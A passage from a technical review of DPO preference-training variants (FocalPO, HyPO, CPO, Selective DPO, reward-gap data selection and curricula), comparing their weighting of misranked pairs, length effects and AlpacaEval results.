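| Mistral-7B, SFT | 20.6 / 18.6 / 16.4 | 21.5 / 21.4 / 17.0 | 22.5 / 20.1 / 17.1 |

On Llama, FocalPO gains 6.5 points over DPO in LC win rate but only 2.3 in raw win rate, which would be consistent with shorter answers. Liu and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess. They don't report seeds either, and the gains on Mistral are below two points, so those could be noise. The best support for FocalPO comes from Yuan and colleagues, who included it as a baseline for their own method. Its LC win rate was above DPO's in all four of their settings, by 0.8 to 4.2 points.

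Liu and colleagues also tested the opposite emphasis, with a factor of (1 − p)^γ and γ = 1. This did worse than DPO, while the usual FocalPO, with γ = 0.05, did better. They conclude that a model learns more from pairs it can already rank. But the exponent in the opposite test was 20 times larger. With γ = 1, a pair at u = 1 loses half its DPO weight, and a pair at u = 3 about nine tenths. The model may have done badly because it learned too little from easy pairs, rather than because hard pairs did harm. A fairer test would use γ = 0.05 in both directions.

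### The reference's log-ratio as a target margin

The argument for giving these pairs more weight starts from how DPO uses the reference model. In this section, a model's log-ratio is the log of the ratio of its probability for the chosen answer to its probability for the rejected one. It is negative when the model favours the rejected answer. We write u for the trained model's log-ratio minus the reference model's, with the difference multiplied by β.

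Suppose the reference's log-ratio is −10 and training has raised the model's log-ratio to −2. The model still ranks the pair wrongly, because it gives the rejected answer about seven times the probability of the chosen one. But u depends only on the improvement, which is 8. With β = 0.1, u is 0.8 and the gradient weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.310. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

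Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, express the same point in terms of margins. They show that, as β grows, the DPO loss divided by β approaches

max(0, reference's log-ratio − model's log-ratio)

This is a hinge loss whose target margin is the reference's log-ratio, and DPO is a smoothed version of it. If a pair's reference log-ratio is −10, a model can exceed the target and still assign a higher probability to the rejected answer.

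DPO is less abrupt in practice than this picture suggests, because actual training uses a small β. With β = 0.1, the model in the example ranks the two answers equally at u = 1, where the pair's weight is still 0.269. With β = 0.01, the weight at the tie is 0.475, close to its starting value of 0.5. At that β, premature satisfaction matters only for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly by 100 nats or more.

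Errors that large are probably rare, but smaller ones are enough when β is higher. With β = 0.1, a pair that starts at −30 has a weight of only 0.047 by the time it reaches a tie. Yang and colleagues report a standard deviation of 47 for the log-ratios of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own ranked answers, so values around −30 should be common and values below −100 unusual. They also estimate that for 45.5% of pairs, even the best model under the RLHF objective would favour the rejected answer. That model's log-ratio is the reference's plus the reward difference divided by β, so a reward difference of 1 with β = 0.1 raises −30 only to −20.

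They conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only when this sum is positive for every pair. That seems too strong. Chen and colleagues' formula shows that if the data contain the true proportions of votes, DPO has the same optimum as RLHF whatever the sign of the sum. With one label per pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this also happens on correctly ranked pairs. The condition identifies pairs that the shared optimum leaves in the wrong order. Whether that is a fault depends on how much one trusts the reference model.

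### HyPO: ignoring the reference when it is wrong

Yuan and colleagues keep the reference only where it agrees with the label. Their method, Hybrid-DPO or HyPO, has the loss

−log σ( β · [model's log-ratio − max(0, reference's log-ratio)] )

This method is the same as ordinary DPO for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. For the others, it replaces the reference's log-ratio with zero, so the weight stays above 0.5 until the model being trained gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the weights compare as follows.

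| Reference's log-ratio | Model's log-ratio | u | DPO | FocalPO | HyPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.466 | 0.731 |
| −10 | −2 | 0.8 | 0.310 | 0.299 | 0.550 |
| −10 | −20 | −1 | 0.731 | 0.640 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 2 | −0.8 | 0.690 | 0.613 | 0.690 |

In the cleanest test, DPO and HyPO started from the same SFT version of Llama-3-8B and were trained on UltraFeedback with identical settings, including β = 0.01. On AlpacaEval 2, DPO reached an LC win rate of 24.3% and a raw win rate of 21.9%, while HyPO reached 28.8% and 28.5%. Compared directly, HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9% of the time. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answers to DPO's loss raised its LC win rate to only 26.1% and left its raw win rate unchanged, so HyPO's gain probably doesn't come only from making chosen answers more likely.

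The paper's main results are higher, but they come from a version that also uses a SimPO-trained model as the reference and subtracts a further 10 from every pair's log-ratio difference. Its LC win rates were 32.8% on Mistral-7B Base (DPO 22.6%), 38.9% on Mistral-7B Instruct (DPO 35.1%), 34.7% on Llama-3-8B Base (DPO 24.3%) and 49.5% on Llama-3-8B Instruct (DPO 40.9%). Averaged over raw and LC win rates on the two Llama models, full HyPO beat DPO by 8.9 points. Without the two additions, the lead was 4.7 points, so the change to the loss accounts for about half of the gain. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge throughout, and Yuan and colleagues report no answer lengths or variation across seeds.

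### An unintended bonus for length

HyPO uses the probabilities of whole answers without dividing by length, so it weights pairs A and B differently. With an average log-probability of −1.1 per token, the reference's log-ratio is −165 for pair A and 165 for pair B, so HyPO ignores the reference on pair A and keeps it on pair B. At the start of training with β = 0.01, pair A has weight σ(1.65) = 0.839 and pair B has weight 0.5. An R-DPO penalty with α = 0.005 gives pair B more weight instead, with 0.321 for A and 0.679 for B.

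HyPO therefore gives length-confounded pairs extra weight only because their chosen answers are long. It also keeps that weight above one half until the model assigns a 300-token answer as much probability as a 150-token one, which is an unusual target for a language model. This is likely to make the model's answers longer.

The win rates give mixed evidence on whether HyPO makes answers longer. In the cleanest test, HyPO gained 6.6 points over DPO in raw win rate and 4.5 in length-controlled (LC) win rate, which suggests somewhat longer answers. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full version gained 16.5 raw points and 3.8 LC points. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the LC gain was larger, at 8.6 points against 4.9 raw. Yang and colleagues tested the basic HyPO rule on that model under the name "clipped reference" and found a raw win rate of 17.9%, an LC win rate of 23.9% and a mean answer length of 1,586,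 apparently by AlpacaEval's own measure. DPO's answers averaged 1,896 in their main comparison.

These two lengths may not be comparable. Answers from Yang and colleagues' method, described below, had an average length of 1,879 in the main comparison and 1,702 in the one with the clipped reference, although both used the same setting. Yang and colleagues had switched judges in between, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.1, but the judge can't affect the length of an answer, so the models or their answers must have changed too.

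### Can training correct these pairs?

FocalPO and HyPO conflict less directly than they seem to, because they define a wrong ranking differently. HyPO uses the reference model's probabilities, as Chen and colleagues do, while FocalPO uses the implicit margin, which is zero for every pair before training starts. Liu and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues as showing that DPO fails to correct wrong rankings by the implicit reward model before training, but at that point the implicit reward doesn't rank either response in a pair above the other. In Chen and colleagues' runs, implicit margins mostly grew even where the probabilities stayed in the wrong order, so their result is evidence of the problem HyPO addresses but offers little evidence about pairs whose implicit margin is negative.

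The methods conflict most clearly on pairs that are wrong by both measures, such as the one in the table whose log-ratio has fallen from −10 to −20. DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.731, which FocalPO lowers and HyPO raises.

Giving wrongly ranked pairs more weight corrects some of the rankings, but not many. In the like-for-like test, the model gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 55.9% of held-out pairs with DPO and 60.4% with HyPO. HyPO's loss is designed to fix wrong rankings, but it still left about 40% of the pairs in the wrong order. Liu and colleagues don't report this share for FocalPO.

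Yang and colleagues ran a more extreme test with their own method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which subtracts a positive margin from u for every pair. They first degraded the reference model by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on rejected answers from 20, 30 or 40% of the data. Then they trained it with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. Each cell gives the AlpacaEval 2 LC win rate, raw win rate and mean length, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

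| Data used to spoil the reference | DPO | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 17.2% / 16.8% / 1,958 | 27.6% / 22.5% / 1,699 |
| 30% | 15.5% / 15.0% / 1,894 | 27.4% / 22.9% / 1,686 |
| 40% | 16.0% / 15.4% / 1,907 | 24.3% / 20.5% / 1,714 |

CPO did much better in each case, with shorter answers. Under both methods, the share of pairs that had improved on the reference but were still ranked wrongly rose at first. It then dropped quickly under CPO, while many pairs remained in that state under DPO. This supports the view that a stronger push can correct wrong rankings, at least when the reference model has recently learned bad behaviour. With the ordinary reference model, CPO's advantage was much smaller, with an LC win rate of 26.6% against DPO's 25.1% and a raw win rate of 25.2% against 24.6%.

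CPO's margin applies to all pairs, so its results don't isolate the effect of giving misranked pairs extra weight. The published margin is a constant γ times the sum of 1/ref(chosen) and 1/ref(rejected). For pair A, 1/ref(chosen) is e^330, which would keep the weight at 1 throughout training, so the experiments presumably used a milder form. The results also vary erratically with γ. Raising it from 0.15 to 0.20 increased the LC win rate from 26.3% to 32.6%.

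### Are the labels sound?

More weight helps only if the labels on misranked pairs are mostly right, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. When the reference model ranks a pair correctly but the label is wrong, HyPO trains the policy more strongly towards the wrong answer than DPO would.

How serious this is depends on how well the model's ranking predicts labelling errors. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong, and the reference model agrees with the true preference 55% of the time. It then disagrees with 46% of the labels, but only 12% of those are wrong, barely above the 10% in the whole data set. A model that agrees with the true preference 80% of the time would disagree with 26% of the labels, and 31% of those would be wrong. Since reference models rank pairs little better than chance, and partly by length, their disagreement with a label is weak evidence that the label is wrong. A strongly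 negative implicit margin late in training could be better evidence, if the model has learned something about quality by then.

Both methods could therefore be right. One could ignore the reference model's initial ranking, as HyPO does, and still give less weight to pairs whose margin stays very negative after much training. But when Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the pairs with the highest validation loss, the model didn't improve, so even a pair that the model still ranks wrongly after much training isn't necessarily mislabelled.

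### Two opposite changes, similar gains

Both groups tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on answers to its prompts, so the models and data don't explain the disagreement. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments on the SFT version of Llama-3-8B, the LC win rate was 24.3% for DPO, 27.2% for FocalPO and 28.8% for basic HyPO. Both methods improved on DPO, although FocalPO gives less weight to one kind of misranked pair and HyPO gives more weight to another. The 1.6-point difference between them is small enough to be chance. Yuan and colleagues also tested full HyPO, but not FocalPO, on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, on Qwen2.5-7B and on the HelpSteer2 data. In those tests, HyPO beat DPO by 5.3 to 10.1 points of LC win rate.

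DPO's own results vary widely between studies. For DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, judged by GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate is 48.2% in Liu and colleagues' paper, 40.9% in Yuan and colleagues' and 25.1% in Yang and colleagues'. The highest and lowest figures come from the same preference data. This 23-point range is several times larger than the gain from either way of reweighting, so part of each reported gain may depend on how well the DPO baseline was tuned.

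## Leaving hard pairs out of the training data

FocalPO gives less weight to some pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and MixDPO keeps small-gap pairs but orders the data from easy to hard. Gao and colleagues simply deleted the hardest pairs. Their method, Selective DPO, used half of UltraFeedback and beat published results for DPO on the full data set by a wide margin. However, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* reports gains from keeping only the hardest tenth of several data sets.

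### How Selective DPO chooses its pairs

Selective DPO measures a pair's hardness by its validation loss, which is its average DPO loss under three models trained on halves of the data that did not include it. To get these losses for every pair, the method randomly splits the data in half three times and trains a copy of the SFT model on each half, making six auxiliary models. It keeps a set percentage of the pairs, those with the lowest validation losses, and trains the original SFT model on them with ordinary DPO, from the lowest loss to the highest. It would probably drop pair A, which had a validation loss of 0.913 in the earlier example, even though the judge rated its chosen answer far above the rejected one.

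Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback, about 30,000 pairs, and 60% of the smaller Argilla set in preliminary tests. They chose 50% based on earlier results on the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, which they also used for the final evaluation, though with a different judge. Keeping much less also hurt performance, because the model then saw only the simplest pairs.

Ranking the pairs takes more computation than training on them. It uses six models, each trained on half the data, which together take as much computation as three full passes. The whole procedure therefore takes about 3.5 times as much training computation as a single DPO run.

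### What the hard pairs cost

Gao and colleagues measured how much hard pairs hurt training by training SFT versions of Mistral-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B in three ways: on all pairs in random order, on all pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. They trained each model with three seeds and used ArmoRM to compare the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, as in their label-reversal test.

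Gao and colleagues report that overly difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models on UltraFeedback, and by less on the Argilla data. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones. The comparison is fair to plain DPO because they tuned the learning rate for DPO and reused it for the other two versions. But these are raw win rates from a reward model, reported without length-controlled win rates or answer lengths.

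The final comparison used the UltraFeedback dataset, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Each cell gives the length-controlled (LC) and raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, then the raw win rate on Arena-Hard, all in per cent. WPO is a DPO variant that gives more weight to answers the current model is likely to write.

| Method | Mistral-7B, SFT | Llama-3-8B, SFT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 8.4 / 6.2 / 1.3 | 6.2 / 4.6 / 3.3 |
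| DPO | 15.1 / 12.5 / 10.4 | 18.2 / 15.5 / 15.9 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 20.8 / 16.6 | 22.0 / 20.3 / 23.4 |
| WPO | 24.4 / 23.7 / 16.7 | 23.1 / 22.2 / 23.1 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 / 28.9 / 17.0 | 24.9 / 25.3 / 24.1 |

The abstract reports a 9 to 16% improvement over DPO, measured in percentage points of raw win rate. In length-controlled (LC) win rate, Selective DPO gains 12.0 points over DPO on Mistral and 6.7 on Llama. It leads WPO by only 2 to 3 LC points, and the table doesn't show variation across seeds.

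Selective DPO's lead over DPO also depends on a weak baseline. Gao and colleagues tried five learning rates for their own method but copied the DPO figures from Meng and colleagues' SimPO paper. The lead shrinks to 0.6 LC points on Llama and 4.5 on Mistral against the plain DPO models that Yuan and colleagues later trained as baselines for HyPO.

Dropping hard pairs also lowered Mistral's maths score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Many of the dropped pairs were mathematical. Gao and colleagues also found that the model often had the right answer but gave it in a conversational reply instead of the format the test requires. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral's score to 28.6%. Gemma was hardly affected, scoring 43.7% after Selective DPO and 44.4% after DPO.

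### Wrong labels or too difficult?

Reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, and correcting only the labels that ArmoRM judged wrong helped very little. Gao and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which trains partly on the reversed label. They assumed that each label was right with probability 0.6, which changes a pair's gradient weight from σ(−u) to 0.6 − σ(u). This weight is 0.1 at the start, reaches zero at u = 0.41 and is negative after that, so training shrinks any larger margin. LC win rates barely changed, going from 15.1% to 15.2% on Mistral and from 18.2% to 17.7% on Llama.

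Gao and colleagues ran two further tests with the SFT version of Mistral-7B on the Argilla data. In one, they mixed some random pairs into every batch of the easy-to-hard run, because a sudden change in the kind of data might have made the model forget what it had learned from easy pairs. In the other, they varied the learning rate. Neither change prevented the decline.

They conclude that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity, but their own examples seem to support this only in part. Among the Argilla pairs near the 60% mark, where performance begins to fall, they show a long addition and a translation from Japanese into Filipino, both correctly labelled. These could well be too difficult for a 7-billion-parameter model. The three hardest pairs look different. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from another. The rejected answer is "Yes." and the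 chosen one is a long, excited monologue about passports. In the three easiest pairs, the rejected answers have the same childish style as that monologue, and the chosen ones are plain.

The auxiliary models seem to have learned from most of the data that responses in this style lose, but in the hardest pairs those responses are labelled as preferred. Gao and colleagues describe two of the three as mislabelled. Reversing 40% of the labels was too broad a test to detect this, because it would correct a small group of errors at the top of the ranking while spoiling many good labels below it. Reversing only the hardest 5% would be more informative.

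### Larger models tolerate harder pairs

If capacity is the problem, larger models should benefit from more of the data. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the Argilla pairs from easy to hard, with ten runs per size. They fitted a parabola to the ArmoRM win rates during training. On average, it peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion model, 71% for the 7-billion model and 81% for the 14-billion model.

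The trend is consistent with their explanation, but difficulty and the number of updates rise together in such a run. A larger model might also peak later because it needs more updates at its learning rate, regardless of how difficult the pairs are. Stopping each model at the same points in a randomly ordered run would help separate the two effects. Gao and colleagues also used 3-billion-parameter auxiliary models to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model. This gave some benefit, but less than using the larger model's own ranking.

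### Likelihood displacement

Hard pairs could also do harm even when they are neither too difficult nor mislabelled. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied DPO's tendency to lower the chosen answer's probability along with the rejected one's, which they call likelihood displacement. They trace it to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly.

Their simplest example is a model that learns to prefer "No" to "Never" and becomes more likely to say "Yes". A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's internal state is a single number, and a word's score is that number times the word's position on a line. "Never" is at −1.2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. Raising the state by 0.5 lowers the score of "Never" by 0.6 and that of "No" by 0.5, so the odds of "No" over "Never" rise by about 10%, as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by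 0.5, so its odds over "No" grow by a factor of 2.7. In a real model, training can also change the words' positions, which may offset the increase in the odds of "Yes".

When Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, the model's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had shifted probability from the chosen refusals to harmful answers. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers reduced the problem.

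The similarity score adds up the model's internal states over the tokens of each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared norm of the chosen answer's sum. A high score predicts displacement. The raw score depends heavily on token counts. If every token had the same internal state, with squared norm 1, pair A (300 tokens chosen, 150 rejected) would score 300 · 150 − 300² = −45,000, and pair B (150 chosen, 300 rejected) would score 150 · 300 − 150² = 22,500. A filter on raw scores would therefore tend to delete pairs with short chosen answers and leave a larger share of length-confounded pairs in the data. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens in the answer removes this effect.

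Selective DPO probably also drops many near-identical pairs. Two almost identical answers have similar implicit rewards, so the margin is close to zero and the validation loss is close to 0.693. If the auxiliary models rank 70% of held-out pairs correctly, such pairs sit at about the 70th percentile of difficulty, above the 50% cut-off. However, displacement can't explain the damage from the hardest pairs, whose answers must differ a lot for the auxiliary models to give the wrong one a much higher implicit reward. Gao and colleagues don't report how the probabilities of the chosen answers changed, so it's unclear how much displacement contributed overall.

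### Widening the reward gap

Developers who generate their own pairs can choose how much the two answers differ in quality. The usual method, which Meng and colleagues used for their Instruct models, pairs the best and worst of about five sampled answers. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that using this method with more samples can eventually make results worse. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt, 46.9% with 20 and 42.0% with 400.

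In one study, researchers sampled 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM. For each prompt, they picked seven answers: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained a separate DPO model on each of the 21 possible pairings for the Base and Instruct versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, 84 models in all.

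The best results usually came from answers two standard deviations above and below the mean. The table shows a repeat with 400 samples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where the chosen answer is always the one with the highest score.

| Score of the rejected answer | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 38.4% |
| The mean | 48.2% | 48.8% |
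| One below | 48.3% | 49.8% |
| Two below | 49.1% | 50.2% |
| The lowest of all | 42.0% | 42.0% |

Pairs with a small score gap are clearly bad here, although the gap may not be the only reason. When the rejected answer scores two standard deviations above the mean, training also makes one of the model's best answers less likely. Rejected answers that score anywhere from the mean to two standard deviations below it work about equally well.

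It is harder to explain why performance drops when the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring one. Xiao and colleagues argue that a very large reward gap saturates the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. But the DPO loss uses implicit rewards, not the reward model's scores, and every pair starts with an implicit reward margin of zero. Their loss curves suggest overfitting, because training on the best and worst answers gave the lowest training loss but not the best model. The lowest-scoring answers may have obvious faults, such as ending mid-sentence, so the model may be learning to avoid mistakes it rarely makes.

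They also tried rejected answers three and four standard deviations below the mean and saw no real difference from using the minimum. This is unsurprising because the lowest of 200 normally distributed scores averages only about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so all three rules must have selected the same answer in most cases.

For practical use, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking the worst of five random samples as the rejected answer and the best of all samples as the chosen one. With 400 samples, DPO that used the answer two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one scored 3.9 LC points higher than DPO on ordinary five-sample pairs. It scored only 0.9 LC points and 2.7 raw points higher than the DPO model Meng and colleagues had reported. Xiao and colleagues don't report variation across seeds.

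### Keeping only the hardest tenth

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* ranks pairs by the implicit margin of a separate model that has already had preference training. In the main experiments, this was a Llama-3-8B model after several rounds of DPO, with its SFT version as the reference. The method keeps the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins. The margins are signed, so the pairs this model misranks most strongly come first. However, the paper's theoretical argument covers only margins of zero or more.

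The target model was the SFT version of Tulu 3, based on Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged its AlpacaEval 2 answers. Each cell shows the LC win rate, then the raw win rate. SHP consists of human preferences from Reddit, while language models or automatic scoring produced the labels in the other three sets.

| Data set | Hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHP | 17.9% / 16.7% | 16.6% / 15.5% | 17.8% / 16.5% |
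| Skywork | 20.6% / 19.4% | 19.6% / 18.6% | 18.1% / 17.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% / 19.5% | 17.5% / 17.5% | 18.4% / 16.8% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% / 19.4% | 18.6% / 18.1% | 18.7% / 17.9% |

The hardest pairs did better than random ones by about one LC point on each of the four data sets, which is less than the sampling error of a win rate near 18% on 805 prompts. Four results in the same direction are more persuasive than one, but they share test prompts and a starting model.

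The starting model had an LC win rate of 2.6%. Training on a random tenth of any data set raised this to at least 16.6%, close to the result of training on all the pairs. Most of the gain must therefore come from something the model can learn from almost any sample of pairs, so the choice of pairs can make little difference.

### Why the two selections disagree

Ranking pairs by highest validation loss is nearly the same as ranking them by lowest held-out margin, so the measures of hardness differ mainly in which model's margin they use. Gao and colleagues used auxiliary models that started from the target model and were trained on the same data set, so their hard pairs are those that contradict the rest of the data. The other method's selector was trained on different data, and its hard pairs contradict what it learned from them. Even so, replacing it with a Gemma 2 or Tulu 3 selector changed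 little. Reward models trained on the three selections from Skywork scored 74.9 to 75.9% on the RewardBench test.

Both groups used UltraFeedback, so the data can't explain the disagreement either. The baselines explain more of it. The implicit-gap paper claims to beat SDPO, which it attributes to Gao and colleagues. But it describes SDPO as selecting pairs with a large policy margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Selective DPO works. It also kept only 10% of the pairs for this baseline, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and found that very small selections did worse. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about Selective DPO.

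The findings still conflict, because if the hardest pairs do harm, training on them alone should be worse than training on random pairs, and on Tulu 3 it wasn't. One possible explanation, from Zhang and colleagues, is that the value of a pair depends on the model being trained. They estimated a pair's influence as the dot product of its gradient with the average gradient on a set of validation pairs. A positive dot product means that a small update on the pair should lower the validation loss.

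They tested this by splitting 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continuing DPO on each third separately, with Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on test pairs, as one would expect from pairs selected for agreeing poorly with similar data. With the highest third, the test loss fell and then rose, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third lowered the test loss steadily.

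Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on the 1-billion-parameter model, so Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that are faster to compute. One is the model's implicit margin on the pair after a short first round of training. The other is the pair's loss under that model minus its loss under a model trained on the validation pairs. Their method keeps pairs in the middle range on both scores, which removes the hardest pairs that the implicit-gap method would keep and the easiest pairs that Selective DPO would keep.

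The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval prompts after training on UltraFeedback. The baseline is each model's own SFT version, so the figures aren't comparable with those above.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random 64% | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected 64% | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| The pairs left out | 61.2% | 58.3% |

The pairs left out still improved both models on this test, though much less than the selected pairs did. They number only about half as many as the selected pairs and include both very easy and very hard ones, so the experiment can't show which kind was less useful.

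The selected pairs overlapped more between models of the same family than between families, and selecting by GPT-4's ratings helped Llama but not Qwen on AlpacaEval. This suggests that a pair's value depends on the model, which could reconcile the two results if Tulu 3 can learn from pairs that Mistral-7B can't. But no one has tested both selections on the same model, with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard pairs.

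The word "gap" adds to the confusion. Xiao and colleagues' results favour pairs with large score gaps, while the implicit-gap method selects pairs with small implicit margins, and a pair can have both. In 2025, Huang, Wu and colleagues proposed a measure that selects such pairs, where an external reward model gives the two responses clearly different scores but the model in training has not yet learned the difference. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, this measure reached 80.9% on Llama and 71.1% on Qwen, which was better than using all pairs on both models and almost equal to Zhang and colleagues' own method on Qwen.

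### Length after selection

Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three levels of difficulty, then compared the chosen answer's length and the length gap between the two answers across levels. Harder pairs tended to have longer answers, but the distributions overlapped so much that length predicted difficulty poorly. Dropping the hardest half therefore probably changed the length gap in the data very little.

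The trained model's answers nevertheless seem to have become longer. DPO's raw win rate was below its length-controlled win rate, by 2.6 points on Mistral and 2.7 on Llama, whereas Selective DPO's raw win rate was higher than its length-controlled one, by 1.8 points on Mistral and 0.4 on Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers and suggest that a bias in the data is the cause, but they don't report mean lengths. Another possible cause is that the remaining labels are more consistent, so training shifts the model further towards every trait they reward, including length.

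Selecting by implicit margin can change the length gap directly, because the margin is a sum over tokens. If the selector's log-ratios are mostly positive, keeping the lowest margins favours pairs like B and removes length-confounded ones, and if they are mostly negative, it does the opposite. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* also tried dividing each reward by the answer's length before ranking the Skywork pairs. This lowered the resulting reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 75.9% to 74.2%, so length may have contributed to the selection's success, although the paper reports that a further test ruled it out as the only explanation. The win rates don't show a consistent effect on answer length. Training on the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback instead of all pairs raised the raw win rate by 2.7 points and left the LC win rate unchanged, which suggests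 longer answers, but on Skywork the LC win rate rose more than the raw one.

Xiao and colleagues don't report the length gap in their pairs or the length of the trained models' answers. For most pairings, the raw and length-controlled win rates of their Llama-3-8B-Instruct models were within about a point of each other, so length alone probably doesn't explain why some pairings did better. ArmoRM may still have given higher scores to longer answers. Counting the tokens in the seven answers selected for each prompt would show whether a wider reward gap came with a wider length gap.

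## Ordering pairs from easy to hard

Selective DPO trained on its easy pairs in order of difficulty, but Gao and colleagues found that shuffling those pairs made little difference. A curriculum relies much more on order, because it keeps the hard pairs and shows them last, in the hope that the model will learn more from subtle preferences once it has learned the clear ones. Most curricula for DPO also change something else, such as the reference model, the loss or how often each pair appears, so a gain over ordinary DPO may not come from the order.

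### What sorting does to the updates

DPO's loss is an average over all pairs, so it doesn't depend on their order. Sorting would change little if training ran until the loss reached its minimum, but in practice runs stop after one or a few passes through the data, and the updates usually shrink along the way. With the common cosine schedule, the learning rate follows half a cosine wave from its peak down to zero. The first half of the steps accounts for 82% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last tenth accounts for 0.16%.

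In a random order, every tenth of the pairs gets about 10% of the total learning rate. Sorting from easy to hard under this schedule cuts the hardest tenth's share by a factor of about 60, which is close to deleting those pairs. A sorted run can therefore beat a random one even if the model gains nothing from seeing easy pairs first. Training with a constant learning rate would remove this effect. A run from hard to easy is also a useful control, because it nearly skips the easy pairs instead.

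### Curri-DPO and its three stages

Pattnaik and colleagues introduced Curri-DPO in 2024 to make models more helpful in general. As Kumar, Smith and Yadav describe it in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the method needs four answers to every prompt, ranked from best to worst by people or a judge such as GPT-4. The best answer is the chosen one in three pairs. The rejected answer is the fourth-ranked one in the easy pair, the third in the medium pair and the second in the hard pair. Training has one stage for each level of difficulty, with the pairs in random order within a stage.

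The score gaps for two invented prompts show a weakness of this scheme.

| Pair | Stage | Answers rated 9, 7, 5, 3 | Answers rated 9, 8.5, 8, 7.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First and fourth | easy | 6 | 1.5 |
| First and third | medium | 4 | 1 |
| First and second | hard | 2 | 0.5 |

The second prompt's easy pair has a smaller gap than the first prompt's hard pair, yet the model trains on it two stages earlier. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection and instead rank all the pairs in their data on a single scale. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) applies easy-to-hard ordering to image generators. A reward model ranks several images for each prompt, and training starts with pairs that are far apart in the ranking.

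2D-Curri-DPO, an extension from 2025, also considers prompt difficulty. This is separate from the gap in quality between the two answers, since a hard question can have a clear winner, for example when only one of two proofs is valid, and a simple question can have two almost equally good answers. Its developers report better results than ordinary DPO and earlier curricula on MT-Bench and two other sets of chat prompts, Vicuna Bench and WizardLM. The gain may mean that prompt difficulty adds useful information. Showing that the easy-first order helps would still require a comparison with training on the same groups of pairs in random order, with everything else unchanged.

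### Replacing the reference model

Curri-DPO also replaces the reference model after each stage with a frozen copy of the newly trained model. Kumar and colleagues explain that this focuses training on the current pairs rather than on what the model has already learned.

Each replacement of the reference model restores gradient weights that had begun to shrink. Suppose the first stage has taught the model enough about good answers that a medium pair already has u = 1.5 before the model has trained on it. With the original reference, the pair would enter the second stage with a weight of 0.182, but the new reference resets u to 0, which raises the weight to 0.5.

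Using each stage's output as the next stage's reference also lets the model move further from the original. At the exact optimum, one stage multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), before normalisation. If three stages all trained on the same reward and each reached its optimum, the combined factor would be exp(3r/β), the same as for one stage with a third of the β (0.033 instead of 0.1, for example). Real stages don't reach their optimum, but adding stages still has an effect in the same direction as lowering β, and Park and colleagues found that DPO's answers were longest when β was small.

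A fair test of the effect of order in a staged method needs a control that divides the pairs into stages at random and replaces the reference model just as often. Comparing Curri-DPO with ordinary DPO on the same pairs isn't enough, because ordinary DPO keeps its original reference throughout.

### A curriculum for safety training

Kumar and colleagues compared ordinary DPO with four curricula, including Curri-DPO, on the same preference pairs. They aimed to train models to refuse harmful requests, including kinds that are rare in the training data.

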